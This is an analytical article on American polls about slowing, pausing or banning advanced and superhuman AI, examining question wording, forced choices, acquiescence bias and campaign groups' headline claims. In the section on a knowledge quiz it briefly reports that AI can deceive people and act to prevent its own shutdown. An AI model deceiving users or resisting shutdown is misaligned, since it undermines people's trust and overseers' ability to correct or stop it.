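Some of these people had consistent views, since a respondent who would most like a pause can still prefer heavy regulation to the present situation, and light regulation to none. Separate ratings record every approach a person finds acceptable, including a third choice. Others may have responded to the word "regulation" and paid little attention to the comparison that followed it. Software-style regulation ranked first among men, people in households earning at least $100,000 and daily users of AI,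 who may have been thinking of the rules they knew best.

Second choices cannot explain all the support for unrestricted development. Among people who scored low on the survey's quiz about AI, 39% supported it, though heavily regulated development and an immediate pause were the group's two most popular approaches. When these people had to choose one position on superhuman AI, only 23% accepted building it through normal business or as fast as possible. So at least 16% of them supported unrestricted development of advanced AI in general but did not accept building superhuman AI in either of those ways. With only about 300 low scorers, the 39% has a margin of error of at least 5.5 points, but the gap between 39% and 23% is too large to be due to chance.

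People who work in AI or machine learning gave even more puzzling answers. 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest share in any group that Bryson Gillette lists. A larger share supported heavily regulated development, their most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. A national sample of 2,000 contains few AI workers, and in an online survey some people who say they work in AI may not.

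Most of this support disappears when people have to choose one option. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in June 2026 to choose between safety rules and no regulation, only 8% chose no regulation. The 73% and 64% in the Future of Life Institute's ratings are therefore best read as the shares who would accept each approach, not the shares who would pick it over the others.

### Knowledge tested and knowledge claimed

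To measure what people knew, Bryson Gillette listed abilities and asked whether AI already had each of them, would gain it within some number of years, or never would. It counted up to 16 correct answers and divided respondents into three groups:

| | High score (12 to 16) | Middle score (8 to 11) | Low score (0 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Opposed to building superhuman AI under current conditions | 72% | 64% | 49% |
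| Accept building superhuman AI | 13% | 15% | 23% |
| Opposed to building expert-level AI under current conditions | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Accept building expert-level AI | 18% | 16% | 21% |

Bryson Gillette concluded that people who know more about AI's current capabilities are more likely to see its risks and to want stronger regulation. The 23-point difference between high and low scorers on superhuman AI is about three times its margin of error, but its meaning is less clear.

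Part of the gap arises because low scorers were more often undecided. Among people who either opposed or accepted superhuman AI, 85% of high scorers, 81% of middle scorers and 68% of low scorers opposed it.

The quiz also measured something close to the attitude it was meant to explain. Two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Slightly under half of respondents got the first right, and fewer got the second. Both answers are supported by evidence, but people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to guess them, and someone who learns that AI can resist being switched off has a direct reason to oppose a more powerful version. The quiz also asked about harmless uses of AI, such as film recommendations and translation. Scores on those questions alone would show whether general knowledge of AI goes with opposition,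 but Bryson Gillette reports only total scores.

Age may also explain some of the pattern. Opponents of superhuman AI were older than average in the full sample, and 47% of the high scorers were 55 or over, while 36% of the low scorers were under 35. Bryson Gillette did not report the pattern within age groups, so the separate effect of knowledge is unknown.

Careless answers are another possible cause. People who click through a survey without reading it will do badly on a quiz and spread their other answers across the options, which would lower opposition from a majority towards the middle. Low scorers found both the benefits and the risks of AI less persuasive than other people did, which fits inattention or indifference better than enthusiasm for AI.

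The relationship between knowledge of AI and opposition to superhuman AI reverses when people rate their own knowledge. Among opponents, 55% said they had at most a basic understanding of AI, and 27% had never used AI tools. Among those who accepted superhuman AI, 36% claimed advanced or expert knowledge, and 42% used AI tools every day.

The quiz therefore suggests that opponents are well informed, although their own accounts suggest otherwise. These findings can both be true because high scorers mostly described their knowledge as basic or working and used AI about as often as everyone else.

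Bryson Gillette noted that frequent users, self-described experts and technology workers tended to share the views of low scorers. These groups supported regulation but were more open to a role for technology companies, which were the low scorers' first choice to decide how to develop advanced AI. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of technology workers and 39% of daily users.

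People who use AI every day may value it more because they see its benefits, and technology workers may also have jobs that depend on it. Some self-described experts may overrate their expertise. Respondents who say yes to everything would add to the pattern, since they would claim expertise and daily use and support every approach on the list. The published results cannot separate these explanations, but they rule out the simple claim that familiarity with AI turns people against it.

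### The claim about 95% of Americans

In the press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure is 100% minus the 5% who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible".

The remaining 95% held very different views. For superhuman AI, they were the 30% who said never, the 34% who wanted confirmation first, the 16% whom Bryson Gillette called ambiguous, about 11% who accepted development through normal business processes, and about 4% who fell into none of these groups. Companies that compete to build a product are following normal business processes, so many of the 11% may not have objected to a race. People without a view did not reject a race either. The same subtraction would support the claim that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, which the institute would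 presumably consider misleading.

The institute also described the 5% as the only people who support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Respondents had not judged the status quo under that description. Bryson Gillette itself classed about three times as many, 16%, as accepting "continued development under current conditions" for superhuman AI. Nolan repeated both the 5%, as support for the status quo, and Tegmark's 95%.

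An accurate version would still have helped the institute's case, since opponents of building superhuman AI under current conditions outnumbered those who accepted it by four to one. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, went further than Tegmark and attributed the views of 2,000 American adults to humanity as a whole. He said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

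### Two more polls in 2026

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to rate their agreement with a long list of principles, including one that closely matched the wording of its statement. In the institute's *New Poll* (2026), 69% agreed that a prohibition on superintelligence should last until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed.

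According to the toplines, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), respondents chose one statement from each of six opposed pairs about AI before they saw that statement. It appeared under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", and nothing before it explained what superintelligence was. 45% agreed strongly, 24% agreed somewhat and 24% were not sure. More respondents agreed with the other principles under that heading, and fewer were unsure. For example, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly, and 14% were not sure.

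The six pairs at least prevented people from supporting both sides. In the last pair, 80% preferred an approach that keeps humans in charge and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. But the first option also promised to protect children, privacy and family relationships, so someone with no opinion on superhuman AI had other reasons to choose it.

This poll treated careless respondents more strictly than the 2025 survey seems to have. The pollster asked about fictional politicians and policies and gave less weight to people who failed such checks. The published margin of error is 4.7 points, compared with 3.1 from the simple formula, so the poll was about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. With that margin, the 5-point difference between 64% in 2025 and 69% in 2026 could be due to chance alone, and the wording also changed.

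Bryson Gillette asked about the subject again at the end of September 2026, this time in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it.

The change from 64% to 58% in a year may not mean that opposition fell, because the first survey covered all adults and the second covered registered voters. The 2025 figure also came from a choice of positions, one of which made approval depend on safety. In 2026, a voter who wanted proof of safety first could reasonably have said either that they opposed building superintelligent AI, because no proof exists, or that they did not, because it might exist one day. Some may have objected only to companies building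 it and would have accepted a public laboratory. The 58% is almost twice the 30% who had said never, so it probably includes many people who would change their answer if someone showed that the AI was safe. Few seem to expect that soon, since 61% of the voters thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

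## The CBS News poll of September 2026: slow down or stop

On 18 September 2026, CBS News published a poll under the headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Less than two weeks later, a Bryson Gillette poll found that 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results can both be true because the CBS headline is about AI in general. It also distinguishes slowing from stopping, so people could favor slower development without supporting a halt.

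CBS also has no AI policy to promote, unlike the campaign groups behind most of the earlier polls. A news organisation wants a story that people will read, but CBS would have had one whatever the results were.

AI was prominent in the news at the time. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. Warnings about rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were also circulating.

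"Slow down" was a familiar phrase with prominent supporters, which may have drawn some people towards it and away from stopping. General attitudes to AI changed little, however. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

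### What the headline can mean

The headline gives no percentages, so "not stop it" could mean that most people rejected a halt, or only that fewer people chose stopping than slowing. In the second case, a large minority could still favour a halt.

CBS also reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Pessimism about AI outweighed optimism, though people were hopeful about scientific advances. Someone who expects new medicines from AI but fears losing control of it has a reason to want development to continue more carefully.

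CBS's May 2026 poll on AI gives an idea of how precisely it measures such views. YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults for CBS News (2026) from 13 to 15 May. The sample was weighted by gender, age, race, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The margin of error was 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 from the simple formula based on sample size alone, so it evidently allowed for the weighting. If the September poll used a similar sample, sampling error would affect its results much less than the choice of answers offered.

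### How a middle option works

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 30 would most like AI development to stop, 45 to slow down, and 25 to continue at its present pace. If a pollster asks them only whether it should stop, the 45 can't give their preferred answer, so they have to compare a stop with what they think will happen otherwise. If 30 of them prefer a stop to the present pace, the poll will show 60% support for stopping.

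Now the pollster adds "slow down" as an answer. All 45 choose it, and support for stopping falls to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind. The first question counted everyone who would accept a stop, and the second counted only those who preferred it to the other answers.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll shows a similar shift among real voters. They were three times as likely to choose a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation as when the alternative was safety rules.

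A middle option also attracts people who have no view, so some "slow down" answers in any poll probably don't reflect a real opinion. A pollster could ask the people who chose "slow down" what they would want if a slowdown proved impossible, to find out how many saw stopping as an acceptable second choice.

Neither figure in the example is the true level of support for stopping. A legislature that can only vote on a bill to halt development should look at the 60%. If it could pass a milder law instead, the 30% would be a better guide to what voters want.

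### Quinnipiac's four options

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, respondents heard four options for what American AI companies should do and picked the one closest to their own thinking. The poll found that 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

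Slowing down beat stopping by 17 points. Even if only 500 people had answered, the margin of error for that difference would have been about 7.5 points before weighting, so the order is not in doubt. A headline like CBS's would also have fit this poll, but it would have left out the three in ten who wanted to stop.

Quinnipiac's stop option was a pause with a fairly weak condition, that safety be evaluated. Evaluating a system's safety is less demanding than proving it safe, since an evaluation can find that the system is dangerous. People who wanted a permanent ban also had to choose this option if they wanted to choose a stop at all. The 30% does not measure the same view as the 30% in the Future of Life Institute's survey who said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI.

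That survey allows a rough check on the effect of the middle option. Just under two-thirds of the adults surveyed for the Future of Life Institute (2025) supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe, when they rated that proposal on its own. Less than half that share chose a stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where they could pick only one answer, even though its milder condition might have been expected to attract more people. The surveys were a year apart and had different samples, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

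Fear of AI was much more common than the wish to stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 43% of respondents therefore had this concern but did not choose to stop. Some of them may have thought a slowdown would give researchers enough time. Others may have doubted that companies or rival countries would obey a halt.

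The kind of harm people feared may also have affected their answers. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Stopping work on new systems would not take existing ones away from criminals or hostile governments, so someone who mainly feared misuse could reasonably want rules on how people use AI and see less point in a halt.

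Independent safety standards had far more support than either stopping or slowing. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet them "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% against. The question did mention a drawback, which many questions about AI regulation do not. At least 9% of respondents supported the standards but chose neither stopping nor slowing when asked about pace. They would evidently accept slower development for safety, without wanting it for its own sake.

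### The same answer beside different alternatives

"Slow down" is a moderate answer when a poll also offers "stop", but without that option it is the most cautious answer, and people who want a halt have to choose it too. Three other polls show how much this affects what a percentage means.

A Verasight poll in January 2024, reported in *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, gave respondents an argument for each side and let them choose neither. A Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025 offered only two approaches. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad.

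| Poll | Alternatives to the slower course | Chose the slower course |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Speeding up, or neither side | 47% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Rapid advancement | About 80% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Calling a slowdown bad, or giving no view | 55% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping, or two other options | 47% |

Verasight and Quinnipiac both report 47%, but Verasight's figure includes people who would have liked to stop AI development altogether, and Quinnipiac's does not. The comparable Quinnipiac figure is 77%, the total for stopping and slowing.

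That total is close to the eight in ten in the Fox News poll, which had no option to stop. It is also close to the Reuters/Ipsos result among people who took a side, 81% of whom called a slowdown good (55% of all respondents called it good and 13% bad). Adding an option to stop therefore seems to split the cautious majority without much changing its size. The comparison is loose, because "careful" development need not be slower, and nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents gave no view.

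### AI in general and superhuman AI

The CBS headline does not show whether Americans would stop superhuman AI, because "AI development" also covers software that people already use and would not want to lose.

Ruth's neighbour thinks nobody should ever build superhuman AI, but suppose he is glad that his hospital uses AI to read scans and would not want all AI development to stop. If a pollster asked him about AI in general, he would probably choose to slow down. CBS would then count him among the people who do not want to stop AI, even though he would vote to prohibit superhuman AI.

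Anyone who wants to stop all AI development should also want to stop work on superhuman AI, so support for stopping superhuman AI should be at least as high as support for stopping all AI. The British polls suggest that it can be much higher.

Quinnipiac's phrase "powerful AI systems" is narrower than all AI but broader than superhuman AI. It excludes simple software, but many people would call the chatbots of 2026 powerful, even though they do not exceed the best humans at nearly everything. Quinnipiac's 30% is therefore a better guide to views on advanced AI than a question about all AI would be, but probably still too low as an estimate for superhuman AI.

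"Slow down" and the conditional answer in the Future of Life Institute's survey are also different middle positions. Under the conditional answer, superhuman AI might never be built, while a slowdown would only delay it, and developers could finish it later even if no one had learned to control it. People who choose "slow down" may assume that the extra time will make AI safe, but the answer doesn't make safety a condition.

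### AP-NORC on pace and human control

CBS's pollster in May and many earlier sponsors used opt-in panels. The AP-NORC Center instead used AmeriSpeak, a probability-based panel, to survey 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The interviews took place online and by telephone (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), which makes it easier to reach people who rarely use the internet. The margin of error was 2.9 points, again wider than the simple formula gives.

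Labow's summary includes no question about stopping, pausing or banning AI, so it does not show how many of the 64% who called development too fast would support any of these. In Quinnipiac's poll the same month, a total of 77% favored stopping or slowing AI, 13 points more than that 64%. The Sentience Institute found a similar pattern in 2023, when more people agreed with slowing AI than said it was moving too fast.

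The 64% figure from the AP-NORC poll seems fairly firm. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey that offered "not sure" as an answer. In that survey, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The share who said too quickly was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, while the other two answers together got 21% instead of 35%. The surveys were seven months apart, but most likely the "not sure" option mainly drew people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow.

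About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This does not show whether they want superhuman AI to be built. Someone who wants the government to ensure that companies build it with reliable controls could give that answer, and so could someone who wants the government to forbid it because no such controls exist.

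Respondents rated each priority separately, so they did not have to choose between human control and other goals. Even so, only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to Fortune. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which did force a choice, 73% preferred safe and responsible development and 23% preferred keeping America's lead over other countries. Trump's main argument against a slowdown had evidently not persuaded most of the public.

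Republicans were less worried than Democrats about the speed of AI development. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. But Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans considered human control of AI a high priority, so Republicans who were content with the pace of AI could still want the government to keep people in charge of it.

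## How much the wording of the question changes the answer

Between April 2023 and September 2026, six polls asked in different ways whether AI development should slow down or stop:

| Poll | What it asked about | What would happen | Answers on offer | For stopping or delaying | Against | Unsure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | "Some kinds of AI development" | A six-month pause | Support, oppose, not sure | 69% | 13% | 18% |
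| Sentience Institute, summer 2023 | Artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | A ban | Agree, disagree, no opinion | 63% of people with an opinion | 37% of people with an opinion | Left out of the count |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Superintelligence | Regulation that aims to prevent it | Agree, disagree, don't know | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Smarter-than-human AI | A prohibition | Not published | 60% | Not published | Not published |
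| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI | No building, either ever or until it is confirmed safe | One of several positions | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| CBS News, September 2026 | AI development in general | Slowing down or stopping | Not in the headline | No figure in the headline | No figure in the headline | No figure in the headline |

The closest substitute for the missing CBS figures is Quinnipiac's poll from the same month, in which 30% chose to stop and 47% chose to slow down.

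The five published majorities lie between 60% and 69%, but the similarity is partly coincidence. Asking about a ban rather than a six-month pause should lower support, while asking about superhuman AI rather than AI development should raise it. Sponsors also choose which results to put in their headlines. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 82% favored not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, but 21% favored a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was safety rules.

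Much of this variation is reasonable, because a pause and a ban are different policies. But a person with a settled view should give the same answer whether a pollster asks them to agree with a statement or to choose between that statement and its opposite. When changing the format in this way changes the answers, many people probably don't have settled views.

### "AI" or superhuman AI

Americans have often leaned towards development when the question was about AI in general. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, used a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. The survey asked the same people about AI and about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, published the two sets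 of results in GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* and GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*:

| Developing | Support | Oppose | Neither | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | 22% | 28% | 10% |
| High-level machine intelligence | 31% | 27% | 29% | 12% |

Changing what the question asked about cut supporters' lead over opponents from 19 percentage points to 4. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the change. Average support fell by 0.24 points on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.04. Before the question about AI, respondents read five examples of its uses, drawn at random from a list that included translation and disease diagnosis. These examples probably made AI sound more useful than the word alone would have.

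More people expected high-level machine intelligence to harm humanity (34%) than opposed developing it (27%). Some respondents evidently did not think the expected harm was enough reason to stop development, or had not connected the two answers. The definition of high-level machine intelligence also falls well short of superhuman AI, because a machine can outperform the median human at a task and still be worse than the best human.

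The technology named in a statement matters less when few people would disagree with the statement anyway. In the same survey, GovAI randomly assigned people to judge whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. On average 82% agreed, and the results were practically the same for all three versions.

Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has measured support for AI development more often than anyone else. From 2020 to 2022, he asked Americans every week how much they opposed or supported it, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average never fell below the midpoint of 4 in 82 surveys, and in April 2022 it was 4.48.

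A newer series, which began in April 2024, shows weaker support in its latest months. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) uses an automated system to recruit 11 people a day from the online pool Prolific and ask how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Jones scores the seven possible answers from −3 to +3, where 0 is neutral and 1 means "somewhat agree". The average was 0.99 over the first 30 days and 0.46 over the 30 days ending 31 May 2026. Support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by about one point a year. Jones predicts that the average will be 0.01 in December 2026 and fall below zero in 2027.

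Even the 0.46 may be too high. The statement favours development, so people's tendency to agree with statements raises measured support for AI here, whereas in most other polls it raises measured support for restrictions. Responses to the Sentience Institute's two opposed statements about regulation suggest that this tendency adds about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, which would leave 0.31. Prolific's users were also less inclined than people on other panels to ban sentient AI.

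Jones concludes that the rapid development of AI has "not yet engendered a desire to pause" it, but his survey didn't ask about a pause. Verasight asked about one in the summer of 2025, shortly after support for development peaked in Jones's series, and 67% favoured pausing AI that outperforms humans until stronger regulations were in place. The two results are compatible, because a person can support further development of AI and still want to pause the most powerful kind.

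The odds that a written explanation from one of Jones's respondents mentioned water or electricity rose about 6.5-fold with each year of the survey. Respondents who mentioned these were presumably thinking of existing data centres, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think about machines that would surpass everyone.

Questions about similar levels of AI can get similar answers. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, opposition to building AI under current conditions was only 7 points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI. In Britain, by contrast, support for a ban was about 40 points higher for smarter-than-human AI than for AI research as a whole. Most of the public evidently starts to object at some level of capability between today's software and superhuman AI, but pollsters have asked about too few levels in between to show which one.

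### Four different results of 64%

The action matters as much as the object, and headlines often blur it. Pollsters have reported the figure of 64% for at least four different questions:

| Poll | What 64% said |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | They support an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it is confirmed safe |
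| Sentience Institute, 2023 | They support a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI (people with an opinion only) |

The first question named no policy, and only the last proposed a ban with no stated end, yet a campaigner could cite any of them as proof that 64% of Americans want to stop AI.

Many questions about building AI don't mention safety conditions, so respondents have to make their own assumptions about them. A randomised experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel things. They then said whether they supported the project. One group read that there were safeguards, another read that there were none, and a control group read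 neither statement.

| Version | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 250 | 42% | 34% |
| No safeguards | 258 | 21% | 60% |
| Safeguards | 260 | 48% | 30% |

Reading that there were no safeguards halved support, a drop of 21 points with a margin of error of about 8. Reading that there were safeguards raised support by 7 points, which could be chance. People in the control group therefore answered more like those told there were safeguards than those told there were none, perhaps because they assumed a large company would have some.

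The experiment was about AI that might have feelings, which is a different worry from AI that surpasses people. If people answer questions about superhuman AI in the same way, a question that asks only whether to build it will understate how many would oppose building it without safeguards. There are few published split-sample tests on superhuman AI, and YouGov's test of three introductions to a question about a six-month pause was too small to detect a difference of a few points.

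### Agreeing, choosing and taking no side

Two measurements roughly indicate how common acquiescence is, meaning the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Pauketat and colleagues' published results imply that at least 8% of people with an opinion agreed with two opposing statements about regulation. Among Mercer's opt-in respondents, 7% said yes to most of a list of unrelated questions.

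Either figure can correct the AI Policy Institute's result on preventing superintelligence, 63% to 16%. Those with an opinion made up 79% of the sample, and 8% of 79 is about 6 points. If these people agree with everything, they are all among the 63%. Dividing them evenly between the two sides gives:

support: 63 − 3 = 60%  
opposition: 16 + 3 = 19%

The second method removes the 7% who say yes to everything and recalculates the share among everybody else:

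support: (63 − 7) / (100 − 7) = 60%  
opposition: 16 / (100 − 7) = 17%

Both methods lower the 63% by about 3 points. The 8% is a minimum, and people may agree more readily with statements about subjects they have never considered. But even if the true figure were 16%, the first method would still leave 57% in support and 22% opposed.

Changing the labels from "agree" to "support" seems to make little difference. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities used both for the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AI Impacts' list, 59% agreed and 58% supported it. In both versions, people judged a single proposal without being offered an alternative.

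The setting of the question may have affected the answers more than its wording did. YouGov put the same statement to Americans twice that summer. In its own June survey, 55% agreed and 18% disagreed. In its July survey for the AI Policy Institute, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 15-point gap between samples of 2,000 and 1,001 people. The July sample consisted of voters, and the questionnaire included many questions about AI's dangers.

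Forced-choice questions remove most of the effect of people's tendency to agree with any statement they are given, but the result then depends heavily on the second option. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 57% chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems were subject to safety rules.

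The same voters answered both questions, so the 19-point fall came from the change in the alternative or from the order of the questions. The regulated option was also unusually attractive because it promised job protections such as retraining for workers. A voter might have accepted a data centre for the jobs while caring little about AI safety. Forced choices can also overstate support for having no regulation. Of these voters, 21% chose unregulated data centres over a ban, but only 6% chose them over regulated ones. Most of the 21% were probably rejecting the ban rather than favouring a lack of rules.

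The wording of a middle answer can also change how lopsided opinion looks. Two polls in June 2026 asked whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center (2026) let them say they were equally concerned and excited, while the AI Policy Institute let them say they were "totally neutral" or not sure.

| Poll | More concerned | More excited | Middle answer | Not sure or no answer |
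|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults | 52% | 9% | 37% | 1% |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | 56% | 18% | 19% | 6% |

Similar shares of people were concerned in both polls, but concern outweighed excitement by almost six to one in the first and by three to one in the second. People who felt both hope and fear could truthfully choose "equally concerned and excited" in the first poll. The middle option in the second was "totally neutral", which didn't describe them, so that poll pushed them to pick a side. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the samples and questions.

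A "not sure" option can have a similar effect, since in the Pew and AP-NORC polls on the pace of AI it seemed to draw few people away from "too fast". The list of answers therefore affects the ratio of supporters to opponents more than it affects the larger side's share. Reports that critics of AI outnumber its supporters "four to one" or "six to one" deserve more suspicion than the majority figures they are based on.

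### Who acts, and at what cost

Mentioning legal enforcement seems to have little effect on support for an AI pause. The AI Policy Institute found 49% support for a "legally enforced" pause, while Rethink Priorities had earlier found 51% support without specifying who would impose it, though the samples differed.

When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June 2026 whether government or companies should lead on safety standards, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies. Support for international action depends more on how the pollster presents it. In July 2023, according to AI Impacts, 41% of voters preferred international regulation and 24% preferred national regulation. In June 2026, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, making it one of the least popular safety measures in the poll. In comparison, 65% supported a formal US government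 review of advanced models and 19% opposed it.

Both 2026 questions included arguments from each side, but the objections differed. Critics of the government review warned of red tape and slower innovation. Critics of the international standards also warned of foreign influence over American companies and of adversaries like China developing AI without restrictions. The 10-point gap may reflect distrust of other countries, the mention of China, or both.

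Opponents of a slowdown cite competition with China as its main drawback, and pollsters can attach that concern to either option in a question. In the same June 2026 poll, after reading that some leaders wanted to stay ahead of foreign competitors, only 19% preferred avoiding new rules and helping American companies develop AI quickly. In another question, 71% put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate. A voter who mainly wanted to beat China could reasonably have chosen speed in the first question and control in the second.

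Surveys that ask whether safety is worth losing America's lead in AI have had mixed results. Public First's American respondents leaned towards staying at the frontier in 2024, while nearly three-quarters of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 put safe development ahead of America's lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 survey in which a majority of voters also preferred stricter rules, even if they could mean losing the lead.

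Public First's respondents had to accept that a named rival would overtake their country, whereas Change Research presented losing the lead as a possibility. Opinion may also have moved between 2024 and 2026. Losing the lead would matter to more Republicans than Democrats. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats consider it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

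Only random assignment can show how mentioning a rival changes answers, and the available evidence is old. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, reading about the risks of an AI arms race with China slightly lowered respondents' support for more investment in military AI, according to GovAI's *Executive summary*. Neither a nationalist message nor a message about AI's threat to humanity had a detectable effect on policy preferences. Few Americans had a reason to follow AI policy in 2018, and both messages have become far more familiar since.

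### A questionnaire that would separate the main positions

Four questions could separate most of the views that existing polls combine. Respondents would first read a definition of superhuman AI, then a statement that some experts expect great benefits from it and others expect grave dangers. Every question would include a "don't know" option.

1. *Should companies develop the kinds of AI that people use today faster, at about the present pace, more slowly, or not at all?* This gives people a place to express their feelings about chatbots, data centres and medical software. Comparing the answers with those to the second question would show how many people object to superhuman AI alone, as Ruth's neighbour does.

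2. *Which comes closest to your view of superhuman AI: nobody should ever build it; nobody should build it until independent scientists have shown that it is safe and controllable; companies may build it now under government safety rules; or companies may build it now without new rules?* Respondents would pick one answer, so they could not approve several incompatible approaches, as many did in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The third answer matters because, without it, people who merely want rules may choose a ban. Half the sample, picked at random, would see the answers in reverse order.

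3. *Suppose most independent scientists agreed that a superhuman AI system was safe and controllable. Should companies then be allowed to build it?* Only people who chose "never" or "until" would get this question. Ruth would say yes. Anyone who chose "until" and now says no wants something closer to a permanent ban, while anyone who chose "never" and now says yes was mainly worried about safety.

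4. *Suppose the United States prohibited superhuman AI. Should it keep the prohibition or lift it?* One random half would read that China had adopted the same prohibition, and the other half that China was still trying to build superhuman AI. The difference between the halves would measure how much support depends on what a rival does. To detect a true difference of 5 points four times out of five, the pollster would need about 1,500 people in each half, and more after allowing for weighting.

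## How stable the majorities are

Even a good poll records only what people think at the time. A majority for stopping or delaying superhuman AI would count for more if it lasted from year to year and held in every large group of voters. It would count for still more if people kept their view after hearing the opposing case and when it meant giving something up. A majority that meets one of these conditions may not meet the others. For example, support for a ban could stay at 60% for years but collapse once the ban threatened people's jobs.

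### Why two polls do not make a trend

In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 voters told YouGov that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. In September 2026, 58% of 1,000 registered voters told Bryson Gillette that they opposed companies building it. The two polls asked different questions, so the 5-point difference may not reflect a fall in opposition.

The usual check is to compare the gap with its standard error, which is the margin of error for a difference without the multiplier of 1.96:

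√(0.63 × 0.37/1,118 + 0.58 × 0.42/1,000) = 0.0213

The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the gap is about 2.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 50 times. If the weights were as uneven as those in YouGov's June 2023 survey, the gap would be 2.0 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 20 times.

So the two percentages probably differ by more than chance, but they can't show whether opinion changed, because the questions were different. In 2023, voters agreed or disagreed with a statement about regulation, and people's tendency to agree probably added about 3 points to the 63%. In 2026, voters gave their view of companies building superintelligent AI. Someone who distrusts both companies and regulators could be counted as an opponent in 2026 but not in 2023 without changing their mind. Larger samples would only measure the difference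 between the two questions more precisely.

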